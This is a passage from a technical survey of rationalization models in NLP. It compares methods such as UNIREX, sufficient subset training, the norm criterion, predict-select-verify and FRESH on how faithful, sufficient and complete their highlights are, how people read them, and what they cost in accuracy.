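A highlight is sufficient if it supports the same label as the full text. In a two-part model, this is true for the predictor by construction, because the predictor produced the label from the highlight alone. *UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) therefore says that such models guarantee sufficiency but not comprehensiveness.

This guarantee covers only one predictor and one mask. If we run the whole model again on the highlight, the label may change, because the selector now reads a shorter text. A selector that keeps 20 per cent of the words would cut a ten-word highlight to two. A separate full-text model or a person may also label the highlight differently.

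Some researchers therefore keep a classifier that reads everything and train it so that a short highlight is sufficient for that same classifier.

**Sufficient subset training.** Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, start from the fact that "the highlight alone" is ambiguous, since something has to fill the gaps. They distinguish three kinds of sufficiency by what replaces the other words:

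- *Baseline* sufficiency means that the label stays the same when a fixed placeholder replaces them.
- *Probabilistic* sufficiency means that the label stays the same with at least a chosen probability when random words replace them.
- *Robust* sufficiency means that the label stays the same for every replacement within a set range.

In the "not good" example, if we keep "not" (−3) and replace "good" with a placeholder that scores zero, the total is −3 and the label stays negative. If we replace "good" with a random word instead, and one word in twenty scores more than +3, the label stays negative 95 per cent of the time. Robust sufficiency corresponds to the abductive explanations described earlier, and "not" lacks it if the allowed replacements include "superb".

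Bassan and colleagues prove that finding the smallest sufficient highlight after training is NP-complete for neural networks, even with a fixed placeholder, so every known method needs a search that can grow exponentially with the length of the text. They instead train the network to output a highlight. For each training text, the program does the following:

1. It runs the network on the full text, which produces a label and a score between 0 and 1 for each token.
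2. It highlights the tokens that score at least 0.5 and replaces the others.
3. It runs the network again on the altered text and compares the new prediction with the first label.

The loss has three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda L_{\text{faith}} + \xi L_{\text{card}} .$$

$L_{\text{pred}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong labels on the full text. $L_{\text{faith}}$ penalises the second run when its output differs from the first, and $L_{\text{card}}$ adds up the token scores to keep the highlight short. To simplify tuning, Bassan and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 and searched only for a good value of $\xi$.

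The label comes from the first run, which reads the full text, so the exclusion guarantee doesn't apply. The model is trained to produce sufficient highlights, but the highlight for any particular text may not be sufficient. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the highlight preserved the label on IMDb and on SNLI, a set of premise and hypothesis pairs. SIS is an existing method that searches for a sufficient highlight after ordinary training.

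| Method and replacement | IMDb, text highlighted | IMDb, label preserved | SNLI, text highlighted | SNLI, label preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIS, placeholder | 22.6 | 97.9 | 12.7 | 49.3 |
| Subset training, placeholder | 29.0 | 98.1 | 39.0 | 95.9 |
| SIS, random words | 22.6 | 89.0 | 12.7 | 44.8 |
| Subset training, random words | 49.7 | 95.7 | 53.7 | 95.4 |

On SNLI, subset training preserved the label far more often, though with much longer highlights. On IMDb with placeholders, SIS did just as well with a shorter highlight, so the main advantage of subset training there is speed: it takes about a millisecond per review, while SIS takes about 15 seconds. Accuracy on the full text fell by less than one point in all four cases.

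The highlights trained with random words are less impressive, because they cover about half the text. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Bassan and colleagues found that the highlighted share drifts to 50 per cent when the length penalty is close to zero. They suspect that the network then keeps the arbitrary half it started with, which is probably sufficient anyway. The shares of 49.7 and 53.7 per cent are close enough to 50 that the same may be happening with text. A comparison with randomly chosen halves would show how much the selection contributes.

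A developer can check baseline sufficiency for each new review by running the classifier once more, and withhold any highlight that fails. The check shows whether that review's highlight is sufficient, not just how highlights do on average. But when a review repeats its praise, passing the check doesn't show which words the classifier relied on.

**UNIREX.** Chan and colleagues train a classifier to do well on both of the deletion tests described at the start. The classifier reads the full text, and an extractor scores the words and highlights those with the highest scores. If $L(\cdot)$ is the classifier's loss for the correct label on a given input, $r$ is the highlight and $m$ is a small margin, the added penalties are

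$$L_{\text{suff}} = \max\big(-m,\ L(r) - L(x)\big) + m ,$$

$$L_{\text{comp}} = \max\big(-m,\ L(x) - L(x \setminus r)\big) + m .$$

Suppose the loss is 0.2 on the full text, 0.5 on the highlight and 1.2 on the remaining words, and the margin is 0.1. The sufficiency penalty is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, because the loss is 0.3 higher on the highlight than on the full text. The comprehensiveness penalty is zero, because removing the highlight raises the loss by 1.0, well above the margin. The program averages these penalties over highlights of five lengths, from 1 to 50 per cent of the text. If people have marked the evidence, a further penalty trains the extractor to match their marks.

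In use, the classifier labels the full text before the extractor marks any words, so UNIREX guarantees neither sufficiency nor exclusion.

Picking the highest-scoring words gives no useful gradient, so when the classifier and extractor are separate networks, the two penalties adjust only the classifier. The extractor then learns only from the human marks, and the classifier changes to suit the extractor's highlights. This is legitimate if the classifier comes to rely on the highlighted words. But Chan and colleagues also trained a classifier to suit random highlights, and its comprehensiveness on SST was 0.171, compared with only 0.119 for an ordinary classifier explained with integrated gradients, a standard scoring method. Sufficiency was worse with the random highlights, at 0.327 against 0.258. A better score after this kind of training may therefore be weak evidence that the highlights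 are good.

In another of their comparisons on SST, sufficiency and comprehensiveness diverge. In the last three rows, the classifier and extractor share an encoder and also learn from human marks.

| Training | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with integrated gradients | 0.119 | 0.258 | 93.8 |
| Sufficiency penalty only | 0.166 | 0.152 | 94.2 |
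| Comprehensiveness penalty only | 0.350 | 0.310 | 93.6 |
| Both penalties | 0.302 | 0.113 | 93.7 |

Training for sufficiency alone barely improved comprehensiveness. A highlight can contain enough evidence for the label while much of the evidence remains outside it.

### Redundant praise and incomplete highlights

In a two-part model, the highlight is complete in the narrow sense that it contains every word the predictor received. It may still omit much of the evidence in the text. In the restaurant review, for example, it could include "The food is very delicious" but leave out "I like it very much".

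The usual training objective gives the selector little reason to include both phrases. Suppose each phrase adds 3 to the predictor's score for "positive", and a sigmoid curve turns the score into a probability:

| Highlight | Score | Probability of positive | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither phrase | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| One phrase | 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 |
| Both phrases | 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

The first phrase lowers the loss by 0.644 and the second by 0.046. If each selected word adds a length penalty of 0.01, including the six words "and I like it very much" raises the penalty by 0.06 but lowers the loss by only 0.046. The best selector under this objective therefore leaves them out, and longer training would not change that.

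In *Breaking Free from MMI*, Liu and colleagues argue that the problem goes deeper than the sigmoid curve. Most selectors learn, in effect, to maximise the *mutual information* between the highlight $Z$ and the label $Y$, which is the amount by which the highlight reduces uncertainty about the label:

$$I(Y; Z) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z) .$$

Here $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. If positive and negative reviews are equally common, $H(Y)$ is 1 bit. Suppose a review contains two remarks, and each independently matches the label 90 per cent of the time. Either remark alone provides 0.53 bits about the label, but both together provide only 0.74, so the second adds 0.21 bits once the selector has the first. Liu and colleagues call this diminishing marginal returns.

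The argument depends on the evidence being redundant. Suppose the phrases "very good", "not bad", "not good" and "very bad" are equally common, and only the first two are positive. Either word alone provides no information about the label, but the two together provide 1 bit, so the second word adds more information than the first. Liu and colleagues concede in an appendix that the relation can hold in either direction. Their criticism therefore applies to long reviews that repeat a verdict, which are common in the datasets they use, but not to mutual information in general.

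They also checked for diminishing returns in a trained model. They took the words that people had marked as evidence about a beer's aroma, replaced some of them with random words from the rest of the review, and passed the mixture to the predictor. As the share of marked words rose, accuracy improved and the loss fell, but both changed more slowly above about 60 per cent. Beyond that point, a selector gets only a weak signal to replace the remaining random words.

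**The norm criterion.** Liu and colleagues propose training the selector on a different signal, the length or *norm* of the vector that the predictor's encoder computes from the highlight:

$$\text{selector: } \min\ -\log \lVert \text{Enc}(Z) \rVert_2 , \qquad \text{predictor: } \min\ \text{prediction loss} .$$

Training alternates between the two parts. The predictor learns to classify the highlights, and the selector learns to find highlights that produce long vectors. The mask still acts on the input, so changing the objective doesn't affect the exclusion guarantee.

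The idea comes from research on detecting unfamiliar inputs. A trained network's weight matrices often have *low rank*, meaning they respond to only some input directions and nearly cancel the rest. Words the network has learned to use should point in the directions it responds to and so produce a long vector, and other words should produce a short one.

Suppose, for example, that the encoder adds up the input vectors, keeps the first number and discards the second. Each phrase of praise is (3, 0), and an irrelevant phrase is (0, 3). One phrase of praise gives a norm of 3. Adding the irrelevant phrase leaves the norm at 3, while adding a second phrase of praise raises it to 6, so both phrases of praise contribute equally.

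In the same example, if a phrase of criticism is (−3, 0), adding it to one phrase of praise reduces the norm to zero, so the selector would get a larger norm by highlighting only one side of a mixed review. A real encoder may represent praise and criticism so that they don't cancel, but the criterion doesn't require this. The criterion also doesn't distinguish genuine evidence from anything else the predictor has learned to use. If the predictor has learned that a full stop signals a positive review, a full stop may also produce a long vector.

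Liu and colleagues compared the norm criterion with the standard objective on beer and hotel reviews, with about 15 per cent of the text highlighted. The table gives the F1 score for overlap with human marks and the recall, which is the percentage of human-marked words that the model also highlighted. Both are averaged over five seeds.

| Aspect | F1, standard | F1, norm | F1, both objectives | Recall, standard | Recall, norm |
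|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 66.5 | 72.7 | 75.2 | 59.7 | 65.3 |
| Beer aroma | 65.8 | 68.7 | 71.3 | 64.7 | 67.2 |
| Hotel service | 46.8 | 48.6 | 49.5 | 54.6 | 56.3 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 35.6 | 39.8 | 40.4 | 48.7 | 53.4 |

Recall matters most for completeness. It improved for every aspect without longer highlights, but by at most 5.6 points, so the norm criterion recovers only a small part of the missing evidence. Some of the remaining evidence could not have fit in highlights of this length. For beer appearance, people marked 18.5 per cent of the words and the model selected 14.8 per cent, so recall could hardly have exceeded 80 per cent. The gain on aroma may be due to chance, because the standard model's F1 had a standard deviation of 10.4 points between seeds. The paper also overstates the improvement on hotel service over the best earlier method. Its figure of 5.1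 per cent uses the score for both objectives together, whereas the norm criterion alone improved on that method by 3.2 per cent.

Using both objectives gave the best results. Liu and colleagues explain that the norm gives a weak signal early in training, when the highlight contains little genuine evidence, and the prediction loss gives a weak signal later.

### What readers think a highlight means

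Readers usually see only the highlighted text and the label, so they have to guess what the highlighting means. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* argues that two-part models can lead them to guess wrong.

1. People look for two things in an explanation: what caused an action and what purpose it served. "She drank the water because she was thirsty" supplies both.
2. People also attribute purposes to things that have none. In a psychological experiment from 1944, viewers described moving geometric shapes as if the shapes had emotions and intentions.
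3. A reader will therefore see a highlight as the result of a purposeful choice. It may look like a *summary*, made before the decision without an answer in mind, or like *evidence*, chosen to support a decision already made.
4. The architecture of a two-part model settles only the order of the steps: the selector chose some words, and the predictor labelled them. It does not rule out a dominant selector, which has already made the decision.
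5. So a highlight can be faithful in the sense of the exclusion guarantee and still give the reader a false idea of how the model reached its decision.

Their invented film review shows how serious this could be: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose the selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews. It classifies the review as negative because of that word but highlights only "disappointed", and the predictor then labels the review negative too. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would make the label positive. A reader who wanted to challenge the label would argue about "disappointed" and never learn of the prejudice.

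Most of the argument is convincing, but the evidence for its steps is uneven. Step 3 draws on research about how people explain human behaviour, and Jacovi and Goldberg did not ask readers what they took a highlight to mean. For step 4, they trained a separate network to guess a model's label from the mask alone, without any of the words. On IMDb, where guessing at random would score 50, the network scored 69 for Lei and colleagues' model and 54 for FRESH. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this doesn't prove the predictor used the pattern in the mask. The pattern might also come from the reviews themselves, for example if positive reviewers tend to give their verdict earlier.

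They also conclude that two-part models can't guarantee that the highlighted text is sufficient for the decision. This only seems to contradict Chan and colleagues, because the two papers are about different decisions. The word "disappointed" was sufficient for the predictor's decision, since the predictor received nothing else, but the selector had already decided based on "Iran".

**Predict, select, verify.** Jacovi and Goldberg propose to make the evidence reading true by changing the order of the steps.

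1. The predictor labels the full text.
2. The selector highlights some words.
3. The predictor labels the highlight alone, and the program accepts the highlight only if this label matches the first.

The decision uses the whole text, so the selector can no longer influence the label and accuracy doesn't fall. The predictor must handle both full and partly masked texts, so it is a BERT model trained on a mixture of the two. Sufficient subset training has a similar structure, but its check is part of training and need not be run when the model is in use.

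This remedy removes the exclusion guarantee and doesn't catch the failure in the Iran example. A full-text predictor might label the review negative because of "Iran". The selector could then highlight "disappointed", which would pass because the predictor would label that word negative too. Jacovi and Goldberg are right that the selector did not cause the decision, but the highlight still omits the word that did.

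The check also accepts too many highlights. A predictor has to output some label even for an empty text. If that label is "positive", an empty highlight passes for every positive review. Jacovi and Goldberg recognise that many highlights will pass, so they say the selector needs a further standard for choosing among them. They suggest explaining why the model chose one class *rather than another*, since people usually want to know this when they ask for a reason. That narrows the choice, but the check still can't show which words caused the original decision.

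Developers can still accurately say of a verified highlight that "these words are enough for the model to give the same label". With a two-part model, they can say that "the final prediction used only these words". They should tell readers which statement applies to their model.

### Testing highlights on people

Jain and colleagues tested whether FRESH's highlights are sufficient for a person to label the text. They took 100 random test texts from Movies and 100 from MultiRC, and showed each highlight to three annotators without the rest of the text. The annotators chose a label, rated their confidence from 1 to 4, and rated how easy the highlight was to read from 1 to 5. The accuracy figures use the annotators' majority label.

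| Highlight | Movies, accuracy | Movies, readability | MultiRC, accuracy | MultiRC, readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by people | .99 | 3.82 | .87 | 4.16 |
| Random, single span | .84 | 3.80 | .65 | 3.49 |
| Random, scattered words | .65 | 2.07 | .58 | 2.39 |
| Lei and colleagues' model, single span | .88 | 4.17 | .57 | 3.63 |
| Lei and colleagues' model, scattered words | .84 | 2.90 | .66 | 2.19 |
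| FRESH, single span | .92 | 3.88 | .69 | 3.68 |
| FRESH, scattered words | .87 | 3.63 | .65 | 2.50 |

The clearest result is that people find single spans easier to read than scattered words. This held for every method on both datasets.

FRESH's .92 on Movies is less impressive given that random spans scored .84. The highlights covered 30 per cent of these long reviews, so even a random span averaged more than 200 tokens and usually revealed whether the critic liked the film. On MultiRC, FRESH's spans scored .69 and random spans .65, a difference that could easily be due to chance with only 100 texts. The annotators were also no more confident with FRESH's spans (2.78) than with random ones (2.85).

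The human-marked highlights scored .87 on MultiRC, so short highlights can contain enough evidence for a person, but FRESH's highlights usually did not. This may be partly because FRESH's importance scores come from a full-text model that was poor at the task, with an F1 of .68.

This test measures whether people can find the *correct* label from a highlight, not whether the highlight helps them understand the model, whose prediction may be wrong. Chan and colleagues came closer to testing understanding by giving five annotators 50 sentences from SST with some words highlighted and asking which label the model had probably predicted.

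| Highlight | Correct guesses (%) | Confidence (1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0 | 3.02 |
| Marked by people | 81.2 | 2.88 |
| UNIREX, separate networks | 83.6 | 2.77 |
| A2R with human marks | 41.2 | 2.83 |

The first two rows involved no model, and the true label counted as correct. The annotators did worse with human-marked highlights than with none, even though they could read the whole sentence in both cases. Perhaps they gave the highlighted words too much weight, which would fit the claim that readers see a purpose in highlighting.

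The result for A2R, a two-part model, is the most troubling. The researchers had also trained it to match human marks, so its highlights looked sensible, but its labels were often wrong. Readers saw good evidence for one label and assumed that the model had chosen it. They guessed the model's label correctly less often than a coin toss would have, yet were nearly as confident as with human marks. The study is small and agreement among annotators was only fair, but noise is unlikely to explain the 42-point gap between A2R and UNIREX.

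### From highlighted words to concepts

In the A2R example, the highlight showed which words reached the predictor but not how the predictor used them. A concept layer is one attempt to show this. *Rationalization through Concepts* (Antognini and Faltings, 2021) combined highlights with concepts, and *Connecting Concept Layers and Rationales to Enhance Language Model Interpretability* (Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) does so in a three-stage model called CLARITY.

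1. A selector highlights a span of the text.
2. A *concept mapper* turns the highlighted part into a list of numbers between 0 and 1, each meant to show how strongly one concept is present.
3. A classifier predicts the label from this list.

CLARITY uses 50 concepts for SST and 200 for DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries in 14 categories. Besides the usual penalty for wrong labels, its training loss penalizes fragmented highlights, large numbers of active concepts, and similarity between concepts.

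The list of concepts lets a developer experiment on the model. Suppose a concept has a value of 0.87 in a review, and the model gives the review a 0.90 probability of being positive. If setting that concept to 0 lowers the probability to 0.40, the concept accounts for a change of 0.50. When the concepts are the classifier's only input, this test directly measures how the final stage uses each one, which a highlight alone cannot do.

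The path from words to concepts is less secure because the concept mapper receives the selected tokens' contextual vectors from an encoder that has read the whole text. The mask acts only at the pooling step, so CLARITY has no exclusion guarantee. An optional connection also passes the encoder's output directly to the classifier, bypassing the concepts. Bailleux and colleagues describe the explanations as faithful and report that predictions from the highlight alone agree with those from the full text 92 per cent of the time, which is a measured form of sufficiency. A developer could restore the guarantee by running the encoder again on the highlighted words alone and removing the direct connection, though this might lower accuracy.

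It's also unclear whether the concepts mean anything to a reader. The model learns them without names or examples, and the penalties make them sparse and distinct but not necessarily recognisable. On restaurant reviews with separate ratings for food, service, ambiance and noise, concept 12 had an activation of 0.87 to 0.88 for all four. Bailleux and colleagues suggest that it captures general sentiment, and they report that the concepts work collectively rather than as separate features. A diner shown a label attributed to "concept 12" would therefore learn very little about how the model used the words "very delicious".

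## What built-in faithfulness costs in accuracy

A full-text model can use every word of a review, but the predictor in a two-part model receives only the highlight, so some loss of accuracy seems inevitable. In theory, a highlight can never allow higher accuracy than the full text, but the size of the loss in practice depends on the task, the length of the highlight and how well the selector chooses words.

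### The limit in theory

Let $X$ be the text, $Y$ the label and $Z$ the highlight as the predictor receives it. The selector computes $Z$ from $X$, perhaps with some random numbers, but without access to the label. The highlight then can't contain more information about the label than the text does:

$$I(Y; Z) \le I(Y; X) .$$

This is a case of the *data processing inequality*. To prove it, we can split the information in the text and highlight together in two ways:

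$$I(Y; X) + I(Y; Z \mid X) = I(Y; Z) + I(Y; X \mid Z) .$$

The term $I(Y; Z \mid X)$ is zero because a highlight adds no information about the label once the whole text is known. The term $I(Y; X \mid Z)$ is the information about the label that the rest of the text adds to the highlight, and it is never negative. Liu and colleagues describe standard training as a search for the highlight with the largest $I(Y; Z)$, which can therefore be at most $I(Y; X)$.

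A selector and predictor together take in the full text and output a label, so they are a full-text classifier. The best possible full-text classifier must therefore be at least as accurate as any such pair.

Losing information doesn't always lower accuracy, though. In the previous section's review with two remarks, each remark independently matches the label 90 per cent of the time. Highlighting only one loses 0.21 bits, but accuracy is 90 per cent with one remark or both. Both remarks are right in 81 per cent of reviews and both are wrong in 1 per cent. In the other 18 per cent they contradict each other, so a classifier that reads both can only guess. It guesses right half the time, which adds 9 points to the 81. The second remark improves only the classifier's confidence, which should be about 99 per cent when the remarks agree and 50 per cent when they don't.

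The inequality also compares the best possible classifiers, and trained networks fall short of those. Dai and Goebel found that small BERT models that learned from a larger model's highlights did better on a tenth of the text than equally small models did on all of it. A selector may also help by removing words that would mislead the predictor.

A leaking selector can hide the loss of accuracy entirely. The classifier sees which words were selected, so a selector that encodes its own prediction in that choice could match the accuracy of the best full-text model with useless highlights. A small measured loss is encouraging only if the highlights contain real evidence.

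### FRESH's results from 2020

Jain and colleagues published the best-known comparison, using BERT-type encoders for both the full-text model and FRESH. The scores are macro F1, the average of the labels' F1 scores. For FRESH, the table shows the best of four variants, which combine two ways of scoring words with two shapes of highlight.

| Dataset | Average words | Share kept | Words kept | Full text | Best FRESH |
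|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 17 | 20% | 3 | .90 | .81 |
| AGNews | 30 | 20% | 6 | .94 | .91 |
| Evidence Inference | 349 | 10% | 35 | .73 | .68 |
| Movies | 728 | 30% | 218 | .95 | .94 |
| MultiRC | 297 | 20% | 59 | .68 | .67 |

The largest loss is on SST, where 20 per cent of an average sentence is only three or four words. Long film reviews repeat their verdict, so 218 highlighted words will usually include it several times. In a short sentence, the verdict may appear only once, in a phrase too long to highlight in full. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, give the example "It's just incredibly dull." At 20 per cent, the highlight was "incredibly", which could introduce praise as easily as criticism. When they allowed up to 40 per cent and a free choice of scoring method, the highlight was "incredibly dull".

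Most of the nine-point loss on SST came from choosing the wrong three or four words, rather than from keeping so few. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, trained FRESH on the same dataset with the same 20 per cent budget. When they selected words by attention weight alone, it scored 81.1, almost exactly the 2020 result. When they multiplied each attention weight by its gradient, it scored 87.7, compared with 90.1 for the full text.

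The gradient measures each weight's effect on the class that the support model has predicted, so the scores favour words that support this class. As an earlier section explained, such highlights can reveal the support model's prediction to the new predictor. On IMDb, the same scores gave 87.9 from only 2 per cent of the text, or four words of a 200-word review, against 91.1 for the full text. Four words may be enough to classify a review, but the highlights may also have revealed the support model's prediction. Many mixed reviews contain both "wonderful" and "awful", and the scores can select whichever word matches that prediction.

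The table overstates FRESH's accuracy because it reports the variant with the best test score. The two gradient-based variants scored only .68 and .70 on SST, and the attention variant scored .63 on MultiRC. On Evidence Inference, the best variant ranged from .59 to .73 across seeds, so the loss of .05 is uncertain. Lei and colleagues' model reached .92 on AGNews, so FRESH is not always the most accurate two-part design.

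### How the cost changes with length

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, built a two-part model called LimitedInk that lets the developer set how much of the text it keeps. They trained five versions for each task, keeping 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 per cent of the text. The table shows the version with the best F1, weighted by how common each label is.

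| Task | Full text | LimitedInk | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | .91 | .90 | 50% |
| BoolQ | .47 | .56 | 30% |
| Evidence Inference | .48 | .50 | 50% |
| MultiRC | .67 | .67 | 50% |
| FEVER | .89 | .90 | 40% |

LimitedInk is reported to match the full-text model and sometimes beat it, but the comparison seems to favor LimitedInk. Shen and colleagues appear to have picked the best of five versions of LimitedInk by its score on the test set, while the full-text model had only one version. If five equally good versions differ by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best will on average score about 1.2 points above the typical one. That would be enough to explain the gain on FEVER. The gain on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, is too large for this explanation, but the full-text model scores only .47 there, no better than a coin toss, so beating it is weak evidence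 that the constraint helps.

The best version never highlighted just 10 or 20 per cent of the text, although many earlier models aimed for highlights that short.

Very short highlights are also of little use to human readers. Shen and colleagues took 100 film reviews that their model, LimitedInk, had classified correctly, showed people only the highlights and asked them to guess the sentiment. When the highlights covered 10 per cent of the text, people were right 61 per cent of the time with LimitedInk's highlights and 63 per cent with random ones. With longer highlights, people did better with LimitedInk's than with random ones, and this advantage levelled off at about 40 per cent of the text.

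The accuracy lost at a given highlight length also depends on the number of labels. In Dai and Goebel's image experiments, keeping 15 per cent of each image lowered their largest model's accuracy by 2.0 points with ten categories and 11.7 points with twenty. Although these results are for images, a text classifier that has to tell twenty topics apart will probably need longer highlights than one that separates praise from criticism.

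**Choosing the length for each text.** A fixed share highlights the same proportion of words in a blunt review as in a carefully balanced one. In their 2021 paper, Chrysostomou and Aletras choose the length separately for each text. They start with a trained full-text model and a ranking of the words, then remove the top word, the top two, and so on up to a limit. They keep the length at which the removal changes the model's output the most. With a limit of 20 per cent, the average highlight fell to 16 per cent of the text on SST and AGNews and to 15 per cent on MultiRC. On Evidence Inference it fell from 10 to 7 per cent.

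The shorter highlights usually supported the full-text model's prediction a little less well. With the best fixed scoring method, normalised sufficiency (here, higher is better) fell from .68 to .61 on SST. The method for shortening highlights explains a full-text model after training, and Chrysostomou and Aletras did not test accuracy when a separate predictor reads only these highlights. A developer could use it to select highlights for FRESH, but would have to check whether the label could be guessed from a highlight's length.

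HardKuma learns during training how many words to keep, and the share varies widely between datasets. In the 2022 experiments, it kept 56.8 per cent of the words on SST and 1.9 per cent on IMDb. Compared with a full-text LSTM, it lost 4.1 points on SST and 5.4 on IMDb. Keeping more than half of the words on SST evidently did not prevent a loss, although a better selector might have prevented it with fewer words.

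### New domains

A classifier trained on film reviews may later have to classify restaurant reviews. Highlighting might help by leaving out details specific to films, or it might hurt accuracy if the selector picks the wrong words in unfamiliar text.

Chrysostomou and Aletras tested this in 2022 with two groups of three datasets. The first group is SST, IMDb and Yelp, which have positive and negative labels. The second is Amazon reviews of digital music, groceries and musical instruments, which also have a neutral label. They trained each model on one dataset and tested it on the other two in its group without further training, which gives twelve changes of domain. They compared HardKuma with a full-text LSTM and FRESH with a full-text BERT, and ran everything five times.

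HardKuma did not differ significantly from its full-text counterpart in nine of the twelve tests. FRESH did not differ significantly in five, counting only its two best scoring methods. Chrysostomou and Aletras conclude that such models can perform comparably to full-text models in new domains.

The averages are more informative than the counts. The table shows how many points of F1 the two-part models lost compared with models that read the full text, calculated from the published scores. The FRESH figures are for the version that uses attention multiplied by its gradient.

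| Average loss | HardKuma | FRESH |
|---|---|---|
| Same domain (6 tests) | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| New domain, trained on Yelp (2 tests) | 9.6 | 19.1 |
| New domain, trained on anything else (10 tests) | 0.7 | 2.7 |

For most changes of domain, then, the constraint reduced accuracy no more than it did on the original domain. HardKuma's average loss of 0.7 includes one odd test in which it beat a full-text model that scored only 41.0. Without that test, its average loss is 1.5. Both kinds of model were still less accurate on new domains. When BERT moved from SST to IMDb, the full-text score fell from 90.1 to 84.3 and FRESH's from 87.7 to 81.8.

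Training on Yelp is the exception for both designs. FRESH trained on Yelp scored 59.3 on SST, compared with 86.8 using the full text. Chrysostomou and Aletras suggest that HardKuma's selector learns too much that is specific to the Yelp domain because the training set is so large (476,000 reviews). Their examples fit this explanation. In "A painfully funny ode to bad behavior", importance scores from models trained on film reviews favoured "funny", while those from a Yelp-trained model favoured "behavior", perhaps because restaurant reviewers often discuss how the staff behave.

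The amount of text a model learns to select can also be wrong for a new domain, a problem that full-text models don't have. HardKuma kept 56.8 per cent of an SST sentence when trained on SST, but only 14.1 per cent when trained on Yelp. The Yelp-trained model also kept about the same number of words, around eleven, from IMDb reviews as from Yelp reviews, although the IMDb reviews were longer.

The count of nine out of twelve should also be read with caution, because a test with five runs can easily miss a real difference. HardKuma lost 6.2 points going from SST to IMDb and 3.9 points going from IMDb to SST, and at least one of these losses must be among the nine that were not significant. FRESH's results also depend heavily on how it scores words. From SST to IMDb, it reached 81.8 with attention times gradient and 52.6 with plain attention, which is close to guessing.

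### Misleading text

In theory, a two-part model has an advantage when someone adds misleading text, because the selector can leave it out. This worked on beer reviews but failed on hotel reviews, as an earlier section described. Chen and colleagues ran the same kind of test on five tasks, so we can compare the protection with the accuracy these models normally lose.

They trained all the models on unaltered text and added one sentence to each test text. Random words or a sentence from Wikipedia lowered scores by only a point or two. Sentences designed to resemble the question or contradict the review lowered them much more. For example, the sentence added for the FEVER claim "Jennifer Lopez was married" was "Jason Bourne was unmarried." The table gives the results for a full-text BERT and for a BERT version of Paranjape and colleagues' bottleneck model, averaged over insertions at the beginning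 and end. The scores are accuracy, except on SQuAD, where the model has to find the answer to a question in a passage and the score is F1.

| Task | Full text, original | Full text, misleading | Highlight, original | Highlight, misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.7 | 77.9 | 87.8 | 82.6 |
| MultiRC | 70.7 | 63.0 | 65.4 | 63.6 |
| SQuAD | 87.2 | 59.1 | 77.1 | 56.5 |
| Beer reviews | 93.8 | 59.5 | 93.8 | 88.0 |
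| Hotel reviews | 99.5 | 79.3 | 94.0 | 59.3 |

The highlight model's score falls less than the full-text model's on four of the five tasks, as Chen and colleagues emphasise, but a smaller fall doesn't always mean a better result. On SQuAD the highlight model starts ten points lower and still ends below the full-text model. On MultiRC its score had less room to fall, since always giving the most common answer would score 54.8.

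Whether the protection is worth the cost depends on how often misleading text occurs. On FEVER, the highlight model loses 2.9 points on original texts and gains 4.7 on altered ones. If a share $q$ of the texts is misleading, the two models are equally accurate when

$$2.9\,(1 - q) = 4.7\,q ,$$

which gives $q = 0.38$. The highlight model is the more accurate choice only if more than 38 per cent of texts contain a sentence like the one about Jason Bourne. On MultiRC, the same calculation gives 90 per cent. On beer reviews the highlight costs nothing to begin with, so any amount of misleading text favours it.

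The protection comes from leaving out the added sentence, which the selector often fails to do. When Chen and colleagues put a misleading sentence at the start of FEVER passages, the selector picked the real evidence and left out the added sentence in only 32 per cent of cases. Accuracy was 91.1 per cent in those cases, 83.3 per cent when the highlight contained both, and 73.6 per cent when it contained only the added sentence.

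Training the selector on human-marked evidence narrowed the highlight model's accuracy gap with the full-text model on original texts, but made it more vulnerable to misleading sentences. On original texts, it came within 0.5 points of the full-text model on FEVER, 2.0 on MultiRC and 0.7 on SQuAD. Adding misleading sentences lowered its scores by 8.8, 5.0 and 30.0 points respectively, compared with 5.2, 1.8 and 20.6 without the human marks. On MultiRC, the selector picked the misleading sentence 58.7 per cent of the time, up from 35.8 per cent without the marks. The added sentences closely resemble the question, and a selector trained on human evidence may have learned to select sentences with that resemblance.

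Training that took fewer resources worked better. Chen and colleagues inserted two random Wikipedia sentences into each training passage and penalised the selector for choosing them. On FEVER, accuracy on misleading texts rose from 82.6 to 87.0 per cent, and accuracy on original texts hardly changed. The break-even share of misleading texts fell from 38 to about 25 per cent. The same training raised the accuracy of a full-text model that had also learned from human marks only from 77.1 to 78.7 per cent on misleading texts, so the two-part design has an advantage in this case.

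*Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) describes an attack that adds words to the text so that the selector chooses a different highlight while the prediction stays the same. Training the models to keep their predictions stable did not make their highlights significantly more stable. A developer who measures only accuracy would miss the damage to the highlights.

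### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) compares several two-part designs with a full-text transformer on an easy task, Movies, and a harder one, INAS. INAS contains 954 titles and abstracts from research on invasive species, and the model has to identify which of ten hypotheses each paper addresses. The scores are F1.

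| Model | Movies | INAS |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | .965 | .776 |
| Selector and predictor | .930 | .753 |
| With a third network that reads the unselected words | .955 | .703 |
| A2R | .955 | .654 |
| A2R with added noise | .950 | .618 |

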